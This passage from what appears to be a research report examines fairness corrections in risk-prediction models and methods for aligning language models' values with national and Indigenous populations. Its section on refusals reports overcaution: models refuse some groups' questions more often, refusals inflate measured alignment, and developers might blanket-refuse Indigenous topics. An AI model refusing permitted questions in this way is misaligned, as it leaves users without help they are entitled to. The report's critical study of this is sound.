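Many builders delete ethnicity from the inputs, which works only if the other inputs are unrelated to it. Barmomanesh (2025), in *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*, a doctoral thesis at Auckland University of Technology, notes that most child-welfare models leave ethnicity out. They usually keep a family's past contact with welfare agencies, which Māori families have more of. Another New Zealand analysis, *Factors associated with disparities experienced by Māori children*,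 expected records of earlier involvement to capture some or all of the difference associated with ethnicity.

Deleting ethnicity can also make a model less accurate for the people the deletion is meant to protect. For example, a model without ethnicity data cannot give absences less weight as a warning sign for a group whose pupils often miss school for ceremonies. Researchers disagree about whether models of student success should include race.

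Reweighting keeps every record but changes how much each one counts in training. Suppose 70 per cent of all students graduate, but only 50 per cent of Native students do. The analyst counts each Native graduate as 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 students and each Native dropout as 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. In the weighted records, 70 per cent of Native students graduate, so being Native no longer predicts dropping out. The method assumes that the problem is the mix of records and that the facts in them mean the same for everyone.

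A related method, the disparate impact remover, alters the other inputs until the groups' figures overlap. A Native student whose attendance is typical among Native students would get roughly the attendance figure of a typical student from another group. This assumes that a student's rank within their own group is more informative than the raw number.

Analysts can also constrain the model during training, so that the program minimises

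prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where λ sets how much accuracy the analyst will give up to narrow the gap. The gap could be the difference in how many people the model flags, or in how many it flags wrongly. Somebody has to choose, and any gap in errors is only meaningful if the recorded outcomes are right.

Separate thresholds leave the model unchanged, but the agency acts at a different score for each group. A school might flag Native students whose dropout risk score is above 0.4 and other students whose score is above 0.3. It would then flag fewer Native students who would go on to graduate, but it would also miss more who would drop out. The school would have to defend treating two students with the same score differently, which is legally difficult for an American public school.

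Fitting a separate model for each group lets a factor such as a change of school have a different weight in each, but it requires many records. If Montana had records of only 60 Native dropouts, a model with 24 variables, like the state's, would have fewer than three dropouts per variable. Combining records from several nations provides more data, but assumes that their students drop out for the same reasons.

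### Four corrections on college records

In *Inside the Black Box* (2023), Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues tested reweighting, the disparate impact remover and two methods that act during training. Their data came from a national survey of 15,244 Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. Their models used 27 predictors, including grades and family background, to predict which students at four-year colleges would have a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to finish high school.

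The uncorrected models were right about 77 per cent of the time, but their mistakes differed by group. These are the error rates for one common type of model, a random forest:

| Group | Graduates the model expected to fail | Non-graduates the model expected to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 6% | 73% |
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |

The middle column shows the false alarms, and the last column shows the students whose trouble the model missed. Which error is worse depends on how a college uses the predictions. Using them for admissions would wrongly turn away more Black and Hispanic applicants, while using them to assign tutors would overlook most of the white and Asian students who needed one.

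Reweighting made little difference, so Gándara and colleagues concluded that a shortage of successful minority students in the records was not a key source of the bias. The disparate impact remover worked better, especially for Black students. The most effective method was exponentiated gradient reduction, which repeatedly reweights the records during training to meet a fairness constraint. It narrowed the gaps on all four of the study's fairness measures but closed none completely.

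The remaining method, a meta fair classifier, reduced the gaps in errors but not the gap in how many students the model predicted would succeed. Its results also varied more with the random choice of training records. The other methods lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 points, whereas this one raised it by 10 to 17. This is surprising because a constraint normally limits how well a model can fit, and it may mean the uncorrected model was not strong. The researchers didn't test separate thresholds, which they considered less effective and too controversial for colleges to adopt.

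The study has no results for American Indian students. The survey did let students identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, according to *Status and Trends in the Education of American Indians and Alaska Natives* (2008), a report by the federal education statistics agency, NCES. *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues, 2021), a companion study of the same survey, lists that category among the variables but assesses fairness only for white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and multiracial students.

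Native Hawaiian students fared worse than if they had been left out, because Gándara and colleagues' data put them in one category with Asian students. The correction software required every group to be classed as either privileged or unprivileged, and the researchers classed the Asian category as privileged because of its high graduation rate. If the model underestimated Native Hawaiian students, the correction would have treated them as a group the model favoured.

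### Equal by one measure, unequal by another

Better software would not remove every disparity, because some measures of fairness conflict with each other. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) demonstrates this with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica had correctly reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

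Chouldechova explained this with an identity that holds for any system that flags people:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

In a school, the terms have these meanings:

- p is the share of the group who drop out.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged students who drop out.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of dropouts whom the system flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of graduates whom the system flags, all of them false alarms.

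The identity follows from counting correct and false flags. In a group of N students, the system correctly flags TPR × p × N dropouts. For every correct flag, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the number of graduates, (1 − p) × N, gives the FPR.

Suppose that 10 per cent of one group of 1,000 students and 25 per cent of another group of 1,000 drop out. In both groups, half of the students flagged as likely to drop out do so (a PPV of 0.5), and 60 per cent of the students who drop out were flagged (a TPR of 0.6).

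| | 10% drop out | 25% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Dropouts | 100 | 250 |
| Dropouts flagged | 60 | 150 |
| Graduates flagged | 60 | 150 |
| All graduates | 900 | 750 |
| False alarms as a share of graduates | 6.7% | 20% |

In both groups, half of flagged students drop out, and the system flags the same share of the students who drop out. Yet graduates in the group with the higher dropout rate are three times as likely to have been wrongly flagged.

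The school could lower their false positive rate to 6.7 per cent, but it would have to give up one of the other equalities. If flagged students are still to have an even chance of dropping out, TPR has to fall to 0.2, and the system finds only 50 of the 250 dropouts. If the system is still to find 150 of them, PPV has to rise to 0.75. That requires a more accurate model for that group, and flagged students' chance of dropping out would then differ between groups. The conflict disappears only when the groups have the same dropout rate or the system raises no false alarms.

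In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a high-risk label that was equally predictive for both groups could not also have equal error rates. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. People can't choose which equality to give up by mathematics alone, but they can consider the consequences of a flag. More false alarms may be acceptable when a flag leads to a student getting a mentor, but not when it leads to a child-protection investigation.

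### A correction tested on Māori children

Barmomanesh tested a correction in that setting and reported results separately for an Indigenous people. The data covered 54,411 children in New Zealand about whom someone had reported a concern, mostly about abuse or neglect. The model used about 250 facts, including parents' benefits, convictions and mental health records, to predict whether child-protection services would record a further event within four years.

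Without correction, the model flagged 77 per cent of Māori children and 48 per cent of others. Barmomanesh then added constraints to limit the gaps between the two groups in the share of children flagged and in the rates of false positives and false negatives.

| | Māori, before | Māori, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, among children with no later event | 62% | 52% | 32% | 43% |
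| Missed cases, among children with a later event | 14% | 21% | 36% | 26% |
| Flagged children who had a later event | 71% | 73% | 68% | 64% |

The corrected model passes a common rule of thumb, that the lower group's rate should be at least 80 per cent of the higher group's. But it did so by reducing false alarms for Māori children and increasing them for others. The false alarm rate for all children rose slightly, from 46 to 47 per cent. The model also missed more of the Māori children who later had an event, which harms Māori if those events reflect real danger.

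Chouldechova's identity predicts the result in the bottom row. The figures imply that 64 per cent of the Māori children and 51 per cent of the others had a later event. Because these rates differ so much, evening out the error rates widened the gap in PPV from 3 points to 9, so a flag meant different things for the two groups. Barmomanesh also found that predicted risks matched recorded outcomes less well for each group after the correction. He concluded that the people affected should help decide which kind of fairness to put first.

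A correction designed around one disadvantaged group can shift errors onto another. Some of the new false alarms were for Pacific children, whom the correction had counted among the "others". Their false-alarm rate rose from 44 to 56 per cent, higher than the corrected rate for Māori. Barmomanesh does not regard this as harmful, because the model also identified more of the Pacific children who had a later event and the rate under existing decisions was 58 per cent.

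The fairest comparison for the corrected model may be with the staff who now decide which reports to pursue. The model raised false alarms for 47 per cent of all children with no later event, compared with 42 per cent for staff. But it identified 77 per cent of the children who did have a later event, compared with 62 per cent for staff, and its overall accuracy was higher, at 67 per cent against 60. Nobody has tried the model in practice, so it is unknown what social workers would do with its scores.

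### Too few people to measure

New Zealand has thousands of Māori children in its records, but most schools and many American states have far fewer Indigenous students. Suppose a system wrongly flags 8 of a district's 40 Native graduates, a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent with a 95 per cent interval of about 10 to 35 per cent. If the rate for other graduates is 12 per cent, the system may be treating Native students much worse, or no worse.

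Despite this uncertainty, the district could raise the threshold for Native students until only 5 of the 40 have a false alarm, which would make the rates look almost equal. But the original gap may have been due to chance, in which case the higher threshold would miss real dropouts the following year. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points either way would take records for about 246 graduates. Collecting those would take six years at 40 graduates a year, and the state may have changed the model by then.

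Missing data makes the problem worse. Anahideh and colleagues, who used the same survey as Gándara and colleagues, had 5,521 usable records of students at four-year colleges, but only 1,235 after removing those with any gaps. One of their test sets contained 17 Hispanic and 9 multiracial students. Gándara and colleagues also dropped incomplete records for their main results, though they averaged over 30 random splits of the data, which makes the estimate steadier but doesn't add any students.

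NCES acknowledges that the small American Indian and Alaska Native population makes measurement difficult even in larger surveys. One remedy is to recruit a small group at a higher rate than its share of the population, as the same survey did with Hispanic and Asian students. This would also work for Native students, though less well for any one nation.

### When the record measures the agency

More data would not help if it recorded the wrong outcome. In the earlier example, two districts each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 offend, but police catch 60 offenders in one district and 30 in the other. A model that predicted the arrests perfectly would have a PPV and a TPR of 1 in each district and no false alarms, so it would pass every fairness test based on its errors.

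The model would miss 40 offenders in the first district and 70 in the second. An analyst could make the totals match by forcing it to flag 100 people in each, but this wouldn't reveal who else had offended. That requires evidence from outside the police records.

Critics raised the same problem with New Zealand's early work on predicting child maltreatment. According to *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), a case history from ANZSOG, a school of government, a University of Auckland team developed a model with the Ministry of Social Development, and in 2014 officials gave the new minister, Anne Tolley, a plan to test it. The main outcome this work tried to predict was substantiation, an official finding that someone had mistreated a child.

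Emily Keddell, a social work researcher at the University of Otago, argued that substantiation is a poor measure of how often maltreatment happens. In a passage quoted by NCCPR (2016), an American group that campaigns against unnecessary removals of children, she wrote that many cases go unreported, while agencies pick up even minor incidents in populations under "hypersurveillance". Earlier reports about a family then raise its score, which makes another finding of maltreatment more likely.

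For Māori, the stakes are high because the state already intervenes in so many families. AUT's *Ethnic disparities in child protection* (2019), a study of almost 60,000 children, found that 42.2 per cent of Māori children had been the subject of a report by the age of 18, and that officials had substantiated maltreatment for 20.4 per cent. The Māori objection was also about authority. The Māori Women's Welfare League took a claim to the Waitangi Tribunal over child-welfare reforms that also let agencies share families' information for predictive modelling. The tribunal hears complaints that the Crown has breached its 1840 treaty with Māori.

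The developers considered these concerns. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the modelling, co-wrote a 2013 review of the ethical issues for Māori with five others. Cindy Blackstock, an Indigenous scholar from Canada, assessed that review against a Māori framework for research ethics and acknowledged the Māori expertise behind it. *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment* (Dare, 2013) is a separate ethical review.

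Vaithianathan's supporters make a practical case for the models. *The stakes are too high for this much stupidity*, from the think tank The New Zealand Initiative, points out that workers have a huge amount of data and about ten minutes to decide on each call. A score that summarises the data could reduce both needless investigations and missed abuse. The think tank's *Data analytics for social impact (part one)* adds that her team's approach substantially reduced child hospitalisations in the United States.

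Hospital admissions are a better test than substantiation because they depend less on which families social workers are watching. If the American result is sound, the scores identify some real danger. But it doesn't show whether they would overstate the danger in Māori homes, since a tool can prevent injuries overall and still send investigators to the wrong families more often in one group. Keddell (2026) argues in *Predictive risk decision-making tools in child welfare* that, because of the data behind them, such scores are not necessarily more accurate than human judgement.

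Surveillance is unlikely to explain all of the reports about Māori children. In June 2026, New Zealand's Independent Children's Monitor found that Māori made up 27 per cent of young people but 57 per cent of those in reports of concern and 68 per cent of those in care, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *One quarter of young Māori with reports of concern about their safety* (2026). A quarter of the Māori children reported in the previous year had ten or more earlier reports, and the Monitor attributed the repeated reports to unmet needs. Officials also responded more slowly to urgent reports about Māori. A long record of reports can therefore result from too much state attention or too little help, and a model that only counts reports will treat both cases the same.

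### Who has to show that a score works?

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man in federal prison in Canada, challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess his risk. His case raised the question of whether an agency may use a risk score before checking that it works for Indigenous people. The tools were actuarial, meaning they used fixed rules based on past offenders to turn facts and ratings about a person into a score. They did not use machine learning, but with both methods, a rule that worked for one population may fail for another.

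Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* explains that the results could affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and eligibility for escorted leave. Ewert had complained to the prison service about the tools years earlier. The service admitted there were concerns, closed the complaint in 2005 and said it would review the tools. The Yellowhead Institute, a First Nations-led research centre, reports in *Ewert v. Canada* that a judge and an appeal court relied on that promised review when they dismissed his case in 2007, but that the service never completed the research.

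In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Ewert by seven to two. Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The majority held that the service had breached this duty by relying on tools without showing that they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. Ewert did not have to prove that the tools had overstated his own risk, which would have been almost impossible without the research the service had failed to do. meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018) reported on the day of the judgment that the service effectively had to check the tools for cultural bias or stop using them.

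Small numbers were a weak excuse for the delay, because a large share of federal prisoners is Indigenous. But checking a tool on all Indigenous prisoners together would not fully answer Ewert's objection. He criticises "the Assumption of Homogeneity", the idea that people in a category are all alike, in the subtitle of his own account, *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*. A tool could be accurate on average for Indigenous prisoners while overstating the risk of Métis prisoners and understating that of Inuit prisoners by the same amount.

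## Can instructions or retraining change a language model's default values?

To correct a language model's default values, a developer needs a record of what people value, and most researchers use the national surveys behind the cultural map. Their corrections range from adding one sentence to a prompt to training the model further on survey answers. Each of these methods has brought some models closer to some national averages, but it is less clear whether any would bring a model closer to the values of a people within a nation.

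### Naming a country in the prompt

Cultural prompting means telling a language model which country or culture to answer for. In 2024 Tao and colleagues tried it on the five OpenAI models they had placed on the map. They changed the prompt's wording from "an average human being" to an average human being born and living in a particular country. GPT-4o's average distance from the 107 countries and territories fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

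Prompting GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o to answer as someone from a given country brought their answers closer to that country's for between 71 and 81 per cent of countries. For the rest, it had no effect or made the match worse. Asking GPT-4o to answer as a Finn increased the distance between its answers and Finland's from 0.20 to 2.43.

Cultural prompting doesn't change a model's default values, because it works only when somebody names a culture. Users who don't name one still get the defaults. But it is free, anyone can do it, and its effects go beyond questionnaire answers. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* tested models' advice about a friend with signs of depression. Models rated the depression as more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when given the same information in English rather than Chinese. Naming a culture also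 seemed to change the assessments, though the effect depended on the model.

### Predicting a group and adapting to a person

The effect of bringing a country into a prompt depends on how it is done. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompts on Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The comparison used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 pairs of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and Spanish in Mexico. The plainest prompt put the question in the local language and mentioned no country. The others added a sentence, which for Kenya would be "I am from Kenya", "Answer as if you are from Kenya" or "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?"

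The researchers measured the gap between a model's answer and the answers people in that country gave, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then calculated

directional alignment = gap before − gap after

where "before" is the model's answer in English with no country named. A positive figure means that the prompt moved the model towards the country, and a negative one means that it moved the model away.

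| Model | Local language only | "I am from …" | "Answer as if you are from …" | "How do you think someone from … would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4 started with a gap of 0.343. When it was asked to predict how someone from the country would answer, the gap fell to 0.270, a directional alignment of 0.073, or about a fifth of the original gap. When the user only said where they were from, the gap fell by just 0.007, to 0.336.

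GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.166 on average after the user said "I am from …", but hardly any of that movement brought them closer to what people in that country think. So the model can predict a group's answers fairly well, but it makes poor use of that ability when it answers a member of the group. Claude is an exception, since it did about equally well with all three sentences.

Whether a model should adapt in this way is debatable. Someone who says "I am from Kenya" has not asked for the average Kenyan's opinions and may want a different view. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on this.

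The gap also can't fall to zero when the people surveyed disagree. Each model gave a single answer to each question, so if a country splits evenly between yes and no, either answer leaves a gap of 0.5. Some of GPT-5.4's remaining gap of 0.270 therefore comes from this disagreement.

The gains were largest where a country differs from English-speaking ones in broad, well-known ways. Three of the four models gained most on Jordan. GPT-5.4 gained just 0.010 for Great Britain, 0.018 for French-speaking Canada and 0.025 for the United States, all places where the right answer requires only a few small changes. By topic, GPT-5.4 gained most on religion and science (0.187), but all the models had trouble with trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust and missed Chinese people's unusually high trust.

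### The average member and the actual one

A prompt can make a model's answers match people's better on average while the model misjudges most individuals. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models short profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents, with details such as age, education, occupation and continent. The models answered 55 of the survey's questions for each person. For five of the seven, the profile raised the correlation between the model's answers and the person's, with GPT-5.1's rising from 0.584 to 0.613.

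The researchers then defined the centre of each demographic group as its median answer to every question. They counted how often a model's answers for a person were closer to that centre than the person's own answers were. Answers taken from another member of the same group are closer about half of the time. GPT-5.1's answers were closer 80.8 per cent of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B's were closer 83.2 per cent of the time.

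Some of this is just good guessing. If all you know about a woman is that she is 45 and has a degree, the typical answer for such women is your best estimate of hers. A product does harm when it presents that estimate as personalisation, because it then treats her as typical even if she isn't.

Replacing the profile with a conversation reduced the problem. Zhong and colleagues generated 2,000 dialogues in which a simulated user with a given profile asks for advice about careers or investments. After reading one of these, GPT-5.1 was closer to the group's centre than the person was in 32.4 per cent of cases. In a check on 80 real conversations, three of four models also moved away from the centre. However, GPT-5.1's answers correlated less with the person's after the dialogues (0.539 for careers and 0.574 for investments) than when it had no information about the person.

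The wording of the prompt also matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) asked five open models to play members of 15 demographic groups, and found that they were poor at portraying marginalised groups. Phrasing the prompt as an interview, or signalling the group with a name instead of a label, helped reduce stereotypes. However, names would be an unreliable signal for many Indigenous people.

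### Letting a program write the prompt

A program can search for effective cultural prompts, so people don't have to write them by hand. Eren and colleagues, who tested open-weight models on the cultural map at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also used a program called DSPy to search for better prompts.

One language model generates instructions for answering as a citizen of a given country. The model being corrected answers the map's ten questions under each instruction, for a set of training countries. The program then calculates the average distance between those answers and the countries' real positions, and selects the instructions that give the shortest distance. The researchers test the best instruction on countries not used in the search, rotating the countries so that each is in the test set once.

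| Model | No country named | Prompt written by hand | Prompt found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The figures are average distances on the map. The last column shows results for the better of two search methods, with GPT-OSS (120B) proposing the instructions. The search beat the handwritten prompt for four of the five models. When a much smaller model proposed the instructions, the search was clearly better than the handwritten prompt only for Llama 4.

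Results varied widely between countries, which the averages don't show. The search brought GPT-OSS (120B) 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States, and some prompts made the match worse for particular countries. The search also selects prompts only for a short distance on ten multiple-choice questions. Eren and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt that achieves this may not make a model's summaries or policy advice more appropriate.

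### Steering the model from inside

A more invasive method, called activation steering, changes the model's internal calculations while it runs instead of changing the prompt. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. If a particular pattern in those numbers is associated with religious answers, adding the pattern should make the model's answers more religious.

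Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, applied it to the two axes of the cultural map. They first turned the survey's questions into 600 everyday dilemmas, each with two opposing options. In one of them, a company considers replacing religious holidays with days that staff can choose, and the model has to support or oppose the plan. The researchers used half of the dilemmas to find the pattern. For each one, they ran the model on the situation followed by the secular option, then on the same situation followed by the traditional option, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The average of these differences is the steering vector, v. When the model answers a new question, the program replaces a layer's activations h with

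h′ = h + αv

where α sets how hard to push. A positive α pushes towards secular values and a negative one towards traditional values. The same procedure gives a vector for the other axis, from survival to self-expression.

The researchers tested three small models, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, on Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. Steering combined with a prompt describing the country's survey answers brought the models closer to the countries' real positions, on average, than steering or prompting alone. It also made them somewhat worse at other tasks. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Gemma's accuracy fell from 61 to 53 per cent and Qwen's from 73 to 70.

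The more serious difficulty is that the two axes move together. When Dang and colleagues pushed a model one unit along one axis, it also moved between 0.72 and 0.81 units along the other, depending on the model. Adding a prompt reduced this to 0.53 for Llama but made little difference for the other two models. The link partly reflects a real pattern, since secular countries also tend to be self-expressive (the correlation across countries is 0.47). But the link makes some positions on the map very hard to reach.

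Take a people who defer to elders and ancestors but readily accept different genders and sexualities. Suppose they are one unit more self-expressive than the model and one unit more traditional, and that a push of one unit along either axis also moves the model 0.75 units along the other. If x is the push towards self-expression and y is the push towards secular values, then

x + 0.75y = 1

0.75x + y = −1

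and the solution is x = 4 and y = −4. The program would have to push four units in each of two directions that mostly cancel out, in order to move the model one unit each way. In the experiments, the effect of steering levelled off at an α of about 0.5 or 0.6, so a push that large may not be available.

### Retraining on survey answers

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, is the only one of these methods that changes the model itself. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried it on two of their three models. They used LoRA, a version that needs less computing power. It keeps the model's original numbers fixed and trains a small set of extra ones that adjust its calculations.

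Bielik, the Polish model, did worst at imitating five groups of Americans, such as men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The researchers trained it on each group's most common answers to 236 survey questions about subjects other than religion, a total of 1,180 examples. Training took less than 14 minutes on one chip. They then tested the model on a question it had not trained on, how important God is in one's life.

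Training narrowed the gap between Bielik's answers and people's for all five American groups, by an average of 16.8 per cent. It did so even though the training data left religion out, so the model had learned something general about how these groups answer. But for Chinese groups the gap grew by 50.2 per cent, and for the worst affected, Chinese men over 65 with little education, it more than tripled. Before training, the five groups that Bielik matched worst were all American, and afterwards they were all Chinese, most of them elderly.

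Training had apparently taught the model to give higher numbers for everyone. Higher numbers fit Americans, who are fairly religious, and also Slovaks, whose gap shrank by 10.4 per cent even though the training included no Slovak data. They didn't fit the Chinese respondents, about half of whom had chosen the lowest number on the scale. The average change across all the groups outside the training set was small and not statistically significant, so these differences don't show up in it.

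The same method failed on Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model. Training it on the answers of five Chinese groups widened the gap for four of them by 13.5 to 24 per cent and left the fifth about the same. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that the model was too small, or that its earlier training made it harder to change. The study used only one test question and two models, so it shows that side effects can be severe but not how common they are.

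Builders can avoid the side effects by training a separate set of extra weights for each group and switching between them, so that training for one group doesn't affect the others. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an earlier system, OpinionGPT, which has eleven such sets and lets users choose a perspective. But as with cultural prompting, the model keeps its default values until someone chooses a different perspective.

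Training models to predict survey results has worked better than training them to hold opinions. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) trained models to predict what share of a country's people would choose each option, and their predictions improved even for a survey not used in the training. But every model it tested, with or without this training, understated the differences between countries. The paper advises against using any of them to simulate surveys for now.

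Training a model on more text in a people's language is not enough to give it their values. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) tested six models built for Indian languages against surveys of Indians. It found them no closer to Indian values or practices than global models, and sometimes further away, and prompting helped little. Wedgwood and colleagues found something similar with Jais, a model built for Arabic. Its forecasts of how people in three Arab countries would answer had a directional alignment of −0.022, compared with 0.114 for GPT-5.4.

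Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment in which a model trained on English text with Japanese moral norms matched Japanese morality better than one trained on Japanese text with Western norms. Similarly, a model trained on the online text of many Indigenous languages, which is mostly scripture, could reflect the values in that scripture more than those of the languages' speakers.

### Refusals, caveats and written rules

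A developer can also train a model to decline a question or to hedge. Refusing avoids expressing the wrong values, but a model may refuse some users more often than others. In Wedgwood and colleagues' tests, Gemini gave usable answers to 79 per cent of the forecasting questions, compared with about 97 per cent for GPT-5.4, and its refusals were most common in Arabic. Dang and colleagues found that a richer description of a country, which was meant to help, raised Llama's refusals from 10 to 30 per cent of direct survey questions.

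Refusals can also make a model look better than it is. Gemini's directional alignment of 0.075 in forecasting is slightly higher than GPT-5.4's 0.073, but it covers only the questions that Gemini answered. If an unanswered question counts as no improvement, the figures are

Gemini: 0.79 × 0.075 = 0.059

GPT-5.4: 0.967 × 0.073 = 0.071

and GPT-5.4 comes out ahead.

Refusing makes more sense when the problem is protocol. A chatbot that declined to write a Welcome to Country and told the teacher to contact a local elder would be following protocol. This requires knowing who has the right to speak, but not a people's average opinions. A cautious developer might, however, extend the refusal to everything about Indigenous peoples, whom models already tend to leave out. Caveats are less risky but also less effective. A lesson can open with the true statement that "views differ among Indigenous communities"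 and still tell the settlers' version of events.

Members of the public can also influence a model's values by helping to write the rules that some developers train their models on. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that Huang and colleagues trained a model on principles from the public, which reduced measured bias on nine social dimensions and barely affected general ability. That is encouraging for bias that most people recognise. Such an exercise is less likely to produce a rule about who may tell a particular story, or in which season, unless the people who hold that rule take part. Even then, a process that keeps only the most popular proposals could drop the rule, since few other participants would have a reason to vote for it.

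### Aiming at a people no survey covers

Except for refusals and written rules, these corrections need a target, and national surveys don't provide one for most Indigenous peoples. GPT-5.4 could confidently predict how a Cree person would answer a question if told to, but with nothing to compare the answer to, nobody could tell whether the instruction had moved the model closer to Cree opinion or to a popular idea of it.

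The prompts found in the Los Alamos study also worked for countries that were not used in the search, so a prompt tuned on many surveyed populations might help with a people nobody has surveyed. However, all of the held-out countries are written about a great deal, often by their own people. Much of the text about Indigenous peoples comes from outsiders, and a better prompt can only draw on what the model has learned.

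Wedgwood and colleagues' models forecast best when a country differed from English-speaking ones in obvious ways, and worst when they had to change a few specific answers. Many Indigenous people in Canada or Australia watch the same television as their neighbours and send their children to the same schools, but may disagree with them about land, police and the state. The results suggest that a model would forecast these people's views poorly, because it would have to keep most of its answers and change only those about institutions. A model that relied on broad contrasts would be more likely to exaggerate the differences people expect, such as spirituality, and miss the ones that come from a people's history with a government.

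*WorldView-Bench* (Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily people trying to correct a model can make such a picture their goal. The benchmark uses 175 open questions to measure how evenly a model's answers refer to different cultures. It sorts the references into eight categories, one of which, "Indigenous", covers every continent. The definition of that category begins with "deep spiritual connections to nature" and goes on to sustainability and ancestral traditions. It names no Indigenous thinker or nation, while the definition of Western culture names John Locke and Immanuel Kant.

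The benchmark's score is the entropy of the references, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log n

Here pᵢ is the share of references to culture i, and n is the number of categories. If nine in ten references are Western and the rest are Islamic, S is about 0.16. If all eight categories have equal shares, S is 1, or 100 per cent. The unmodified model scored 13 per cent. An instruction to include several worldviews raised this to 26 per cent, and a system in which separate models represented different cultures reached 94 per cent.

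A system with a spokesman for each culture will mention more cultures. The score doesn't depend on whether the references are accurate, so an invented proverb about Mother Earth counts as much as a correct account of Māori law. The rise to 94 per cent is therefore poor evidence that Mushtaq and colleagues' system represents Indigenous peoples better, since the system could equally have produced more stereotypes.

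Even when a survey includes some members of a people, the usual methods tend to pass over them. Czolgowski and Iyasele chose which groups to correct by how large the gap was at the lowest plausible estimate, which is sensible when samples are small and noisy. But the range of plausible estimates was about 0.30 wide for a group with about 10 respondents and less than 0.05 wide for a group with more than 300. A people with 10 respondents and a measured gap of 0.40 would therefore have a low estimate of about 0.25. A large group with a measured gap of only 0.30 would have a low estimate of about 0.28, so it would get the correction instead.

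An Indigenous people could run its own survey. A random sample of 400 members would estimate the share of members giving each answer to within about 5 percentage points, which is accurate enough for any of these methods. The people would still have to check how the model's builder used the results. If 60 per cent of members supported a mine on their land and 40 per cent opposed it, a model trained on the most common answer, as Bielik was, would learn that the people support the mine.

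## Would more Indigenous data correct the errors?

A model's builders could learn what a people think from a survey, but the model also has to get their language, history and customs right. Its training text contains little that Indigenous peoples wrote about any of these. The obvious remedy is to add more, and this works for language itself.

### A few hours of speech

An expert may need up to 50 hours to transcribe one hour of a recording in an Indigenous language, according to Coto-Solano, Nicholas and colleagues (2022), in *Development of Automatic Speech Recognition for the Documentation of Cook Islands Māori*. Elders' stories and genealogies can therefore sit in an archive where few people can search them or turn them into lessons. The researchers trained software to transcribe Cook Islands Māori, which about 22,000 people speak. The usual measure of such software is

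word error rate = (wrong words + extra words + missing words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

A speech recognition program trained on about an hour of Cook Islands Māori had a word error rate of 64 per cent. In a later experiment, the same type of program reached 18 per cent with just under four hours of recordings, which members of the Cook Islands community had spent three years transcribing. The extra audio may not explain the whole improvement, because the experiments were separate and the later one included people reading stories aloud, which is presumably easier to transcribe than ordinary speech.

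The 18 per cent also applies only to new sentences from the ten people whose voices were in the training data. When Coto-Solano and colleagues tested another program on unfamiliar speakers, its error rate doubled from 23 to 46 per cent.

Wardaman, an Aboriginal language of Australia's Northern Territory, had only two full speakers left in 2025. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) had six hours of annotated recordings for *WARDEN*. Before training on them, the speech model Whisper had a word error rate of 162 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because extra words count as errors. For one three-word phrase, Whisper produced seven words, six of which were "jili". Training on Wardaman cut the rate to 64 per cent, or to 52 per cent when the researchers started from the model's settings for Sundanese, an Indonesian language with similar sounds.

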